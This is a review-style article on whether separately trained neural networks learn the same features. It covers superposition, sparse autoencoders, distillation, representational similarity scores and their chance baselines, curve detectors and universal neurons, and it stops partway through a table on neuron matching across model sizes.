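# Feature Universality and Representational Convergence Across Neural Networks

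## What it means for two networks to share a feature

Feature universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn the same individual features. Representational convergence is the broader claim that the internal representations of networks grow more alike as the networks become larger or more capable. Both claims matter in practice because working out what one network encodes is laborious, and researchers would like the results to hold for other networks too. An important case is distillation, in which developers train one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Whether the student shares a concept that researchers find in the teacher depends a good deal on what "the same feature" means, and the phrase has several meanings in the literature.

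### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", through a series of steps called layers. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are right. Each position in a layer's output list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is the neuron's activation. The whole list of activations for one input at one layer is the network's representation of that input. This list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so a layer with 1,000 neurons places every input somewhere in a space of 1,000 dimensions, called its activation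 space.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, in the simplest case with a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. They also speculated that such features form in other networks.

A feature can also be a direction in activation space, meaning a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) expresses this as a formula. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The next layer can pick out either feature in one step, because layers compute weighted sums.

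Deciding which properties count as features is harder. Elhage and colleagues mostly worked with a definition that counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, which they admit is slightly circular. This is a more serious problem when asking whether networks share features, because the definition makes reliable recurrence part of what "feature" means. Here, a feature is a property that a particular network encodes, as a neuron or a direction, whether or not any other network does the same. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "French text", whether or not a network encodes it.

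Networks also appear to encode more features than they have neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features packed in this way interfere slightly with each other, which does little harm as long as few of them are active at once. In one toy network, five features shared two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In InceptionV1, one layer contains a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which makes those neurons confusing to inspect one at a time. Language models also seem to be short of space for their features. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates that Pythia-410M, a small language model whose layers are 1,024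 numbers wide, would need a width of 1,065 to 1,186, depending on the layer, to hold its features without loss.

The usual tool for separating such mixtures is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations, a, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds a as a weighted sum of directions, a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with one direction for each entry in z. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and non-zero entries in z. Researchers call each entry a latent and treat it as a candidate feature, though it may not be a real one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no training of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises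 a different doubt about transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that reproduce what a layer computes, because many of the features they learn are single neurons already in the original network.

### Four grades of sameness

Two networks can be alike in at least four ways, given here in order of how much each one claims.

- Same outputs: given the same input, the two networks give the same answer.
- Same relations among inputs: inputs that lie close together in one network's activation space lie close together in the other's, and inputs that lie far apart in one lie far apart in the other.
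- Same features: each feature in one network has a counterpart in the other, and a single linear map (a rotation, perhaps with some stretching) carries the one set of directions onto the other.
- Same causal role: altering a feature has the same effect on later computation in both networks.

A small invented example shows the differences. Three networks sort photographs into cats and dogs, and each has a layer of two neurons just before its output. The table gives the activations of these neurons for four photographs.

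| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (1, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (1, 0) |
| Cat outdoors | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Dog outdoors | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.4) | (−1, 0) |

In network A the first neuron encodes the animal and the second encodes the setting. The output layer reads the first neuron and answers "cat" when it is positive. In network B neither neuron cleanly separates cats from dogs, but their sum does, and B's output layer reads the sum. A search for a "cat neuron" in B would fail. Yet B is just A turned through 45 degrees: every distance between photographs is the same, and both the animal and the setting have their own directions. Elhage and colleagues make the general point. Apply any invertible linear map to a layer's activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and the network computes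 exactly what it did before. (Where a layer applies a non-linear rule to each neuron separately, the neurons are special after all, and features have some reason to line up with them.)

Network C gives the same answers as A and B, but it places the two cat photographs on the same point, whereas in A they are 2 apart, and it does not represent the setting. The same outputs therefore do not guarantee the same relations. This also happens in real networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional training, and both draw the same picture of a skull. The picture covers every input the networks are meant to handle, so their behaviour matches completely. Inside, the conventionally trained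 network splits what ought to be one piece of information into redundant fragments and mixes them with unrelated ones, while the evolved network largely does not. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that in networks with two layers and no non-linear rule, the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary even when the outputs are fixed. They chose weights that arranged the items of a learning task in the shape of an elephant without changing the output.

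Two networks can have nearly the same relations between inputs without sharing every feature. If all the distances matched exactly, a rotation or reflection would map one network's representation onto the other's, including its features. In practice the match is approximate, and a small feature can be present in only one network. Suppose A has a third neuron that reads 0.1 when the animal wears a collar and −0.1 when it does not, and B has no such neuron. Two photographs that differ in both setting and collar are then 2.01 apart in A and 2 apart in B. Over all eight combinations of animal, setting and collar, centered kernel alignment, a widely used similarity score with a maximum of 1, is above 0.9999, even though B has no collar feature. Some claims of universality fall between shared relations and shared features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via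 Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes that SAEs on different language models may learn different latents but arrange them similarly relative to one another.

Finally, suppose that B's output layer reads the indoor–outdoor direction instead of the animal direction. B still has the same features as A and still classifies photographs of indoor cats and outdoor dogs correctly, but it mistakes a cat on a lawn for a dog. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that agreement on easy inputs is weak evidence of agreement on other inputs.

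Real networks also hold information that they do not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but overwriting those parts with activations from another image does not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, overwriting them does change the answer, even though probes recover little about the count. A probe that succeeds in both a teacher and a student therefore does not show that either network uses that information.

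It is less clear than it seemed a few years ago whether two networks can build different procedures on the same features. The best-known example, now disputed, comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained small networks on addition modulo 59, the arithmetic of a clock face with 59 hours. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles. Some then appeared to add the two angles, as on a clock, while others appeared to average the two points and find which slice of the disc the average fell in. In one network of the second kind, the slice formula explained about 99% of the variation in output scores, compared with about 75% for the angle formula. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this comparison, using some of the original trained networks and studying whole groups of neurons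 together. It found nearly identical discs in both kinds of network and concluded that both run the same algorithm. It also argued that the angle-adding procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. A more recent candidate is *What, Where, and How* (2026), which studied two language models for code and found that the content of their representations matched, but that where and how they processed it differed. Because it compared only two models, the study cannot show which difference in training was responsible.

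Two networks can meet one of the four grades without meeting all the grades below it. Stretching A's second neuron tenfold preserves the features up to a linear map, but makes the indoor dog the indoor cat's nearest neighbour. The rewired version of B shares A's relations but not all of its outputs. This also explains an apparent conflict between two proofs. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two representations with the same information about the input are equally good for every task that depends only on that input. Braun and colleagues show that the same representation can support different functions. Both results hold because the first concerns what an ideal reader could extract from a representation, while the second concerns what a network's actual output weights do extract.

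### Two ways to train a student

Distillation aims only at the same outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who gave the method its name, explicitly treat a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, free of any particular set of weights. In their version a fresh student learns from the teacher's output probabilities, including those for wrong answers. A photograph of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far greater one than of passing for a carrot, and such differences carry information about how the teacher generalises. To make them count in training, the method divides the network's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

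qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher T flattens the probabilities, so the small ones count for more. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. This left its bias term for "3", a single number, too low. After they corrected it, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's outputs on other digits had evidently carried a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like.

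Developers use the other common form with language models, which they first pretrain on a huge body of general text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The teacher generates text, and developers fine-tune the pretrained student on it, meaning that they continue its training for a while. In a prominent case, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models for two or three passes over 800,000 samples. The two forms are mathematically close. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on a teacher's text amounts to matching its probabilities, with one sampled token replacing the full set at each step. Developers often have to use text because companies that sell access to closed models do not usually release the probabilities, as *StatLLaMA* (2026) notes. In a newer variant, which *Learning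 beyond Teacher* (2026) calls on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher's probabilities supply a target for each token, so this variant also needs a student that can already generate text.

A student trained from scratch forms all its features while learning to match the teacher. A Llama student of DeepSeek-R1, however, formed most of its features before training on the teacher's samples, from its own pretraining text and random initialization. Two or three passes over 800,000 samples are a small addition to pretraining, so they seem more likely to change how the student uses its existing features than to give it many new ones, though only evidence from students' internals can confirm this. Whether such a student has the teacher's concept is therefore largely a question about two separately pretrained networks, and evidence on universality and convergence applies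 to it directly.

### How probable is it that the student has the concept?

The question can now take a definite form. Given that a teacher has a concept, how probable is it that the student has it, before anyone looks inside the student? In symbols, it asks for the size of

P(student has c | teacher has c)

where "has" means that the network encodes the concept c as a feature. This probability is a prior, which an examination of the particular student would then raise or lower. Similar outputs cannot settle it, as network C shows. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give a reason for caution from real language models: the students they examined kept the broad behaviour of their teachers while reorganising, compressing and sometimes discarding the components behind it.

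A high probability that the student has a concept c found in the teacher could also arise in two ways. If nearly every capable language model encodes "French text", the student probably does too, and finding it in the teacher adds almost no information. If few models encode a concept, finding it in the teacher is informative only to the extent that distillation passes the concept on. The probability should therefore be compared with P(student has c), the probability for a similar network that had no such teacher. Showing that the student also *uses* the concept as the teacher does requires evidence from interventions on both networks.

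## How the similarity of two representations is measured

Matching the features of two networks one by one is slow, so most studies of universality and convergence start with a faster method. Researchers feed the same inputs to both networks, record the activations of one layer in each, and compute a single similarity score. Four scores recur in this literature: centered kernel alignment (CKA), mean CCA (canonical correlation analysis), Procrustes distance, and mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN). They often give conflicting results, so a claim that two networks are "similar" is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used and what its value would be for two networks with nothing in common.

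### Four scores and one example

Every score starts from two tables of activations, X for one network and Y for the other. Both tables have n rows, one per input, in the same order. Each column holds one neuron's activations, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers first centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean.

In this version of the example with cat and dog photographs, the neuron that encodes the animal varies twice as much as the one that encodes the setting. The second layout below is the first rotated by 90 degrees, and the third is the second stretched fourfold along its first axis.

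| Photograph | Original | Rotated | Rotated, then stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| Cat outdoors | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Dog indoors | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−4, −2) |
| Dog outdoors | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (4, −2) |

All three layouts encode both the animal and the setting, each along its own direction.

**CKA** compares how alike each pair of inputs is in the two networks. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of rows i and j of X (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for Y. Then

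CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j, including i = j. The score is 1 when one table of dot products is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no neuron in X correlates with any neuron in Y. Rotating a representation or rescaling all of it by the same factor changes nothing, so the rotated layout scores 1 against the original. The stretched layout scores 0.47.

The drop is large because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA into the study of neural networks, rewrites the formula to show that each direction counts in proportion to its variance. Redundant neurons therefore also affect CKA, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. If the original network had four identical copies of its setting neuron instead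 of one, it would encode nothing new, but its CKA with the single-copy version would be 0.86.

**Mean CCA** does not depend on variance at all. The method looks for one direction in each network such that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … and p neurons in the narrower network,

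mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Any invertible linear map leaves this score unchanged, so both altered layouts score 1. This helps when the aim is to find shared features regardless of their strength, but the score needs many more inputs than neurons. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this invariance gives the same value for every layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, whatever the layer encodes. With centred data, this already happens when a layer has one neuron fewer than the number of inputs. If the two networks in the example each had a third neuron, some linear map would almost always match their activations on four photographs perfectly.

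Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different seeds and used each score to guess which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for mean CCA. On transformers, the design behind most language models, all the scores they tried, including mean CCA, did clearly better than chance.

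**Procrustes distance** measures what is left over after rotating one representation onto the other as well as possible:

d² = min ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections R, ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale each table so that its squared entries sum to 1, so d² ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. The rotated layout has d² = 0 and the stretched one has d² = 0.4. The best rotation can also be used to map activations from one model into another. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also includes a stricter variant in which R may only reorder neurons.

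**Mutual nearest neighbours** compares only which inputs are close to which. For each input i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in one network and B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the other. Then

mKNN = average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of neighbours that the two lists share. The actual distances do not enter the formula, as You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, stress. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that one can even bend all the distances non-linearly without changing mKNN, provided that their order stays the same, while the same bending can lower CKA. The stretch does change the order. In the original, the indoor cat's nearest neighbour is the outdoor cat, but after the stretch it is the indoor dog. With k = 1 the score falls from 1 to 0. With k = 2 it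 stays at 1, because both photographs are among the two nearest either way.

| Score against the original | Rotated | Rotated, then stretched |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, squared (0 is best) | 0 | 0.4 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

### Why unrelated networks score above zero

A CKA of 0.47 is slightly below chance here, although it looks like moderate similarity. Randomly shuffling the rows of the stretched layout, so that each photograph's activations in one network are paired with those of an arbitrary photograph in the other, gives an average CKA of 0.49.

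Four inputs are an extreme case, but the problem persists at realistic sizes. Suppose two networks with d neurons each produce pure noise, meaning that every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Let K be the table of dot products for n inputs.

- Each diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ is an input's dot product with itself, a sum of d squares, so it is about d.
- Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products with random signs. It averages 0, and its square averages d.

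The same holds for L. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ cancel out on average, but the n diagonal products do not, and together they come to about nd². In the denominator, Σ Kᵢⱼ² is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from everything else, which is nd(n + d), and Σ Lᵢⱼ² is the same. So

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

For 768 dimensions, a common width for smaller language models, and 1,000 inputs, this is 768/1,768, or about 0.43. Two networks that share nothing still score about 0.43 because every input resembles itself in both. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a slightly more careful approximation from earlier work, which is d/(n + d + 1) when the widths are equal. It also gives about 0.43 here.

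Real activations are not even noise in all directions, and this usually lowers the baseline. Statisticians knew linear CKA for decades as the RV coefficient, and Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give its exact average over all shufflings of the rows:

average CKA = √(βX × βY) / (n − 1), with β = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ are the variances along a representation's principal axes, and β is its effective dimension, which is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and p if it is spread evenly over p axes. Two layers that are each 768 neurons wide and have an effective dimension of 10 have a baseline of only about 0.01 on 1,000 inputs. Width therefore does not determine the baseline, but the two tend to rise together. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models of different widths on 1,024 images and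 found a correlation of 0.88 between the combined width of a pair and the score needed to exceed chance. They also prove that width inflates the score of networks that really are related. If half the variance in each of two networks comes from a shared signal, spread evenly over all directions, the true CKA is 0.25, but the CKA measured on a fixed set of inputs approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

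The baseline for mKNN is far lower and easier to derive. For each input, mKNN compares the k nearest neighbours in each network, drawn from the n − 1 other inputs. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other, which is also the expected overlap. For k = 10 and 1,000 inputs this is about 0.01, whatever the width of the networks.

Even with a low chance baseline, mKNN scores are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the number of inputs. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer, so two representations must match in finer detail to agree on them. Shi and colleagues measured pairs of one vision model and one language model on image sets of increasing size. With k = 10, the median score fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, but it rose from about 2 times to about 14 times the chance baseline.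 Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such multiples are irrelevant, because identical representations would agree on their neighbours at every scale, and an overlap of 1% is far from that. That seems right for a claim that two representations are the same, but a score 14 times chance is still good evidence that they have something in common. Scores from sets of different sizes are roughly comparable if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

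A debiased version of CKA removes the diagonal terms of the tables, which cause the inflation, and corrects for the effects of centring, so that unrelated representations score 0 on average. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people who had viewed the same images. Ordinary CKA was just as high when they shuffled the recordings as when they matched each one to its image. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases, so the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the images. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a widely used corrected estimate can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only some of the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain data but a minor one for artificial networks, where every neuron in a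 layer is available.

### The best of many layers

Because nobody knows in advance which layers of two models to compare, researchers commonly compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. A model with 12 layers and one with 24 have 288 such pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores is well above the average. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would lie nearly three standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues show that, even without independence, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ measures the spread of the chance scores.

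This adds to the effect of width. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the raw maximum CKA can rise with model size even if the models are no more similar.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for both problems that works with any of the four scores, once Procrustes distance is converted into a similarity. They measure the chance level directly, in four steps, instead of calculating it from a formula.

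1. Shuffle the pairing. Put the rows of the second network's table in a random order, so that the activations for a photograph of a cat may now sit beside the first network's activations for a photograph of a bridge. Use the same random order for every layer. Each network keeps its width, its effective dimension and all its internal distances, and only the correspondence between the two is lost.
2. Recompute the reported statistic. If the study reports the maximum over 288 layer pairs, compute all 288 scores on the shuffled data and take their maximum. Repeat with, say, 200 different shufflings.
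3. Set the zero point. Pool the 200 shuffled results with the real one, sort all 201 from lowest to highest, and take the value at the 95% mark, which is the 191st. Call it τ.
4. Rescale. For a real result T, the calibrated score is max(0, (T − τ)/(1 − τ)). A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below τ becomes 0.

Suppose τ is 0.45. A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.15/0.55, or 0.27, and a raw CKA of 0.43 becomes 0. Two unrelated networks get a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time. This 5% limit assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

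The second step is the important one because calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation, as Gröger and colleagues confirmed on random data. For single layer pairs, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, which suggests that both remove the same error.

Shi and colleagues identified a drawback of calibrating a maximum. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the zero point for the maximum ends up close to the highest chance level among all the layer pairs, even if the pair with the best real score has a much lower one. Suppose the best pair has a real score of 0.50 and a zero point of 0.10, while another pair has a real score of 0.45 and a zero point of 0.40. The best pair would get 0.44 if calibrated alone, but calibrating the maximum gives about 0.17. If the highest chance level rises quickly with model size, this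 can remove or even reverse a real upward trend in CKA, which directly affects the evidence for convergence. mKNN and debiased CKA largely avoid the problem because their chance levels are the same for every pair of layers (zero, in the case of debiased CKA).

### What no similarity score can show

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a whole representation, and one feature is usually a small part of it. The collar neuron that network A had and network B lacked barely lowers CKA, because it has only a hundredth of the variance of the other two neurons and CKA depends on squared variances. The other three scores also show little or no difference between the networks: mean CCA is 1, mKNN with k = 1 is 1, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.005 on a scale that runs to 2.

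Ding and colleagues found the same weakness using BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one at a time, starting with those of least variance, and noted when each score changed by more than it would if the model were retrained from another seed. CKA reached that point only after they had removed 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a probe that read a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. A score also describes only the inputs used to compute it, so a comparison on English sentences is little evidence of whether either model encodes "French text".

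A low score, like a high one, doesn't establish whether two representations share a particular feature. The stretched layout has a CKA of 0.47 and an mKNN of 0 at k = 1, but it encodes the animal and the setting as cleanly as the original.

The four scores also cannot measure whether a network uses a feature, because their formulas don't include the weights that read a layer's activations. All four are perfect for network A and the rewired version of network B, even though the rewired network's output layer reads the setting instead of the animal.

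## Curve detectors and other features that recur across networks

To find out whether two networks share a particular feature, researchers have to look for the feature itself. Olah and colleagues did this for a handful of neurons in InceptionV1 and then searched other image classifiers for similar ones. In 2020 they proposed, as a general claim, that analogous features form across models and tasks, and that analogous circuits do too. (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.)

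They called this and two related claims "deliberately speculative", and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong. For universality, they wrote, "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features in several architectures, in networks trained on either ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, or Places365, a collection of scenes. They suspected that the claim was true but left open whether these features were the exception or the rule. If it held strictly, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new network. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that these stopped changing every year.

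### Curve detectors

The best-studied example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation, and together they cover nearly the full circle.

One line of evidence is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron as active as possible. For curve detectors, the result is always an image of curves, even when the procedure also rewards variety. Since every adjustment serves to raise the activation, this shows that curves cause it and don't just appear alongside the real cause.

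An artificial image of this kind might still be unrepresentative, so the team also looked at ordinary photographs. Those that activate a curve neuron most strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels matched the strong activations well, but the weak ones were less clear. Images he labeled as having a good or imperfect curve accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation, although closer inspection showed that many of the others contained faint curves he had missed.

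The team then drew its own curves, which let it vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp corners activated the neurons less strongly, but the activation increased as the corners became rounder. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's activation fell as the next neuron's rose, as expected if all ten neurons in the family detect the same shape at different angles.

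The weights provide separate evidence. Each of these neurons receives input from simpler curve neurons in the previous layer, with positive weights where a short curve would lie along the tangent of the longer one and negative weights where it would bend the opposite way. To test this account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a network and set its weights by hand. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations approximately as InceptionV1's neurons do. This wiring is therefore sufficient to produce curve detection, though the original neurons also have many smaller weights whose role the team could not explain.

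Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ considerably in design. However, the evidence for these detectors is much thinner because the team had not yet made a systematic comparison.

### A feature that nobody expected

Curve detectors were easy to predict, because biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals and they clearly have some use in an image classifier. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious feature, which the researchers noticed only while cataloguing InceptionV1's early layers. Fifteen neurons there respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. Examples include a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

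These detectors are built from two groups of neurons in the preceding layers, one that responds to fine detail in general and one that responds to its absence. On one side, each detector has positive weights from the first group and negative weights from the second; on the other side, the signs are reversed. The next layer uses the detectors' output mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

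Similar neurons exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The researchers also found likely candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. In three other networks, they analysed the incoming weights and found the same two components, one for fine detail and one for smoothness. These shared components are better evidence for universality than another similar-looking neuron, because they concern how the networks compute the feature. Wishful thinking is also a less likely explanation, since nobody had set out to find such a feature.

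### From examples to rates

Both examples come from the part of a vision network where recurrence is most likely. Curves and blurred backgrounds are simple patterns that a few layers can detect. They are also common. The curve neuron the team studied most closely was active at 11% of image positions, even though it covers only one range of orientations. Almost any visual task also requires finding the outlines of objects. A neuron for a rare breed of dog meets none of these conditions, so the recurrence of curve detectors doesn't show how often a typical feature recurs.

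In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured how the share of matching neurons changes with depth. They trained four networks of nearly the same design as AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different seeds. They then ran the same images through two of the networks and correlated every neuron in each layer of one with every neuron in the same layer of the other. In the first layer, 83% of neurons had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, the shares were 63%, 37%, 8% and 25%. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in the second of these layers. The average over all five layers, weighted by the number of neurons, is about 35%. A correlation of 0.5 is not a demanding threshold, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other.

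Many of the unmatched neurons were not unique to one network. Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that kept the number of non-zero weights small. A good prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently. For example, one network might use six neurons to cover the variation among faces and another five, which leaves at least one neuron without a partner. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features there were different or the fitting had failed.

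*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models that differ in architecture and training, including classifiers, self-supervised models and image generators. Two neurons match if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons, with correlations computed across images and positions within them. The method compares several models at once by matching a neuron in each to the same neuron in a generator. It typically found about 50 shared concepts per set of models and images. For photographs of people holding fish, these included heads, hands, shirts, the fish, contours and shading.

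These results show that individual neurons can match even between a classifier and a generator, but not how common such matches are, because the study reports a number of concepts rather than a share of neurons. Correlation can also mislead. In one example, matched neurons in two models seemed to detect a dog's tongue, but both were active where the tongue would normally be even though it was out of sight. Olah and colleagues had raised the same worry about earlier matching studies, noting that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies could correlate strongly while encoding different things.

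For language models, the standard early measurement is that of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron i in one version they computed

excess(i) = average over the other versions of (max ρ − max ρ′)

where max ρ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other version, and max ρ′ is its highest correlation with randomly chosen mixtures of neurons. The mixtures contain essentially the same information, so the difference measures whether individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions do. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold that they admit has no principled basis. In the medium-sized GPT-2 this held for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or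 about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

These figures are low, given that the networks differed only in their seeds. But they are a lower bound on shared features, because the rule excludes any feature that both networks encode as a direction spread over many neurons.

Unlike the rest, most of the neurons that passed are inactive nearly all the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect if each responds to a single property. Many respond to one particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it. Others respond to the position in the text, to plurals or negation, to medical writing, to places in Canada or Japan, or to text in languages other than English. Most of these properties are common in ordinary text.

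*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, so the models use them.

### Larger models share more neurons but a smaller share

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but they had too few models to tell. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, have since measured this in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They count two neurons as a match if each is the other's single best correlate. The cleanest comparison is between pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seeds:

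| Model size (parameters) | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
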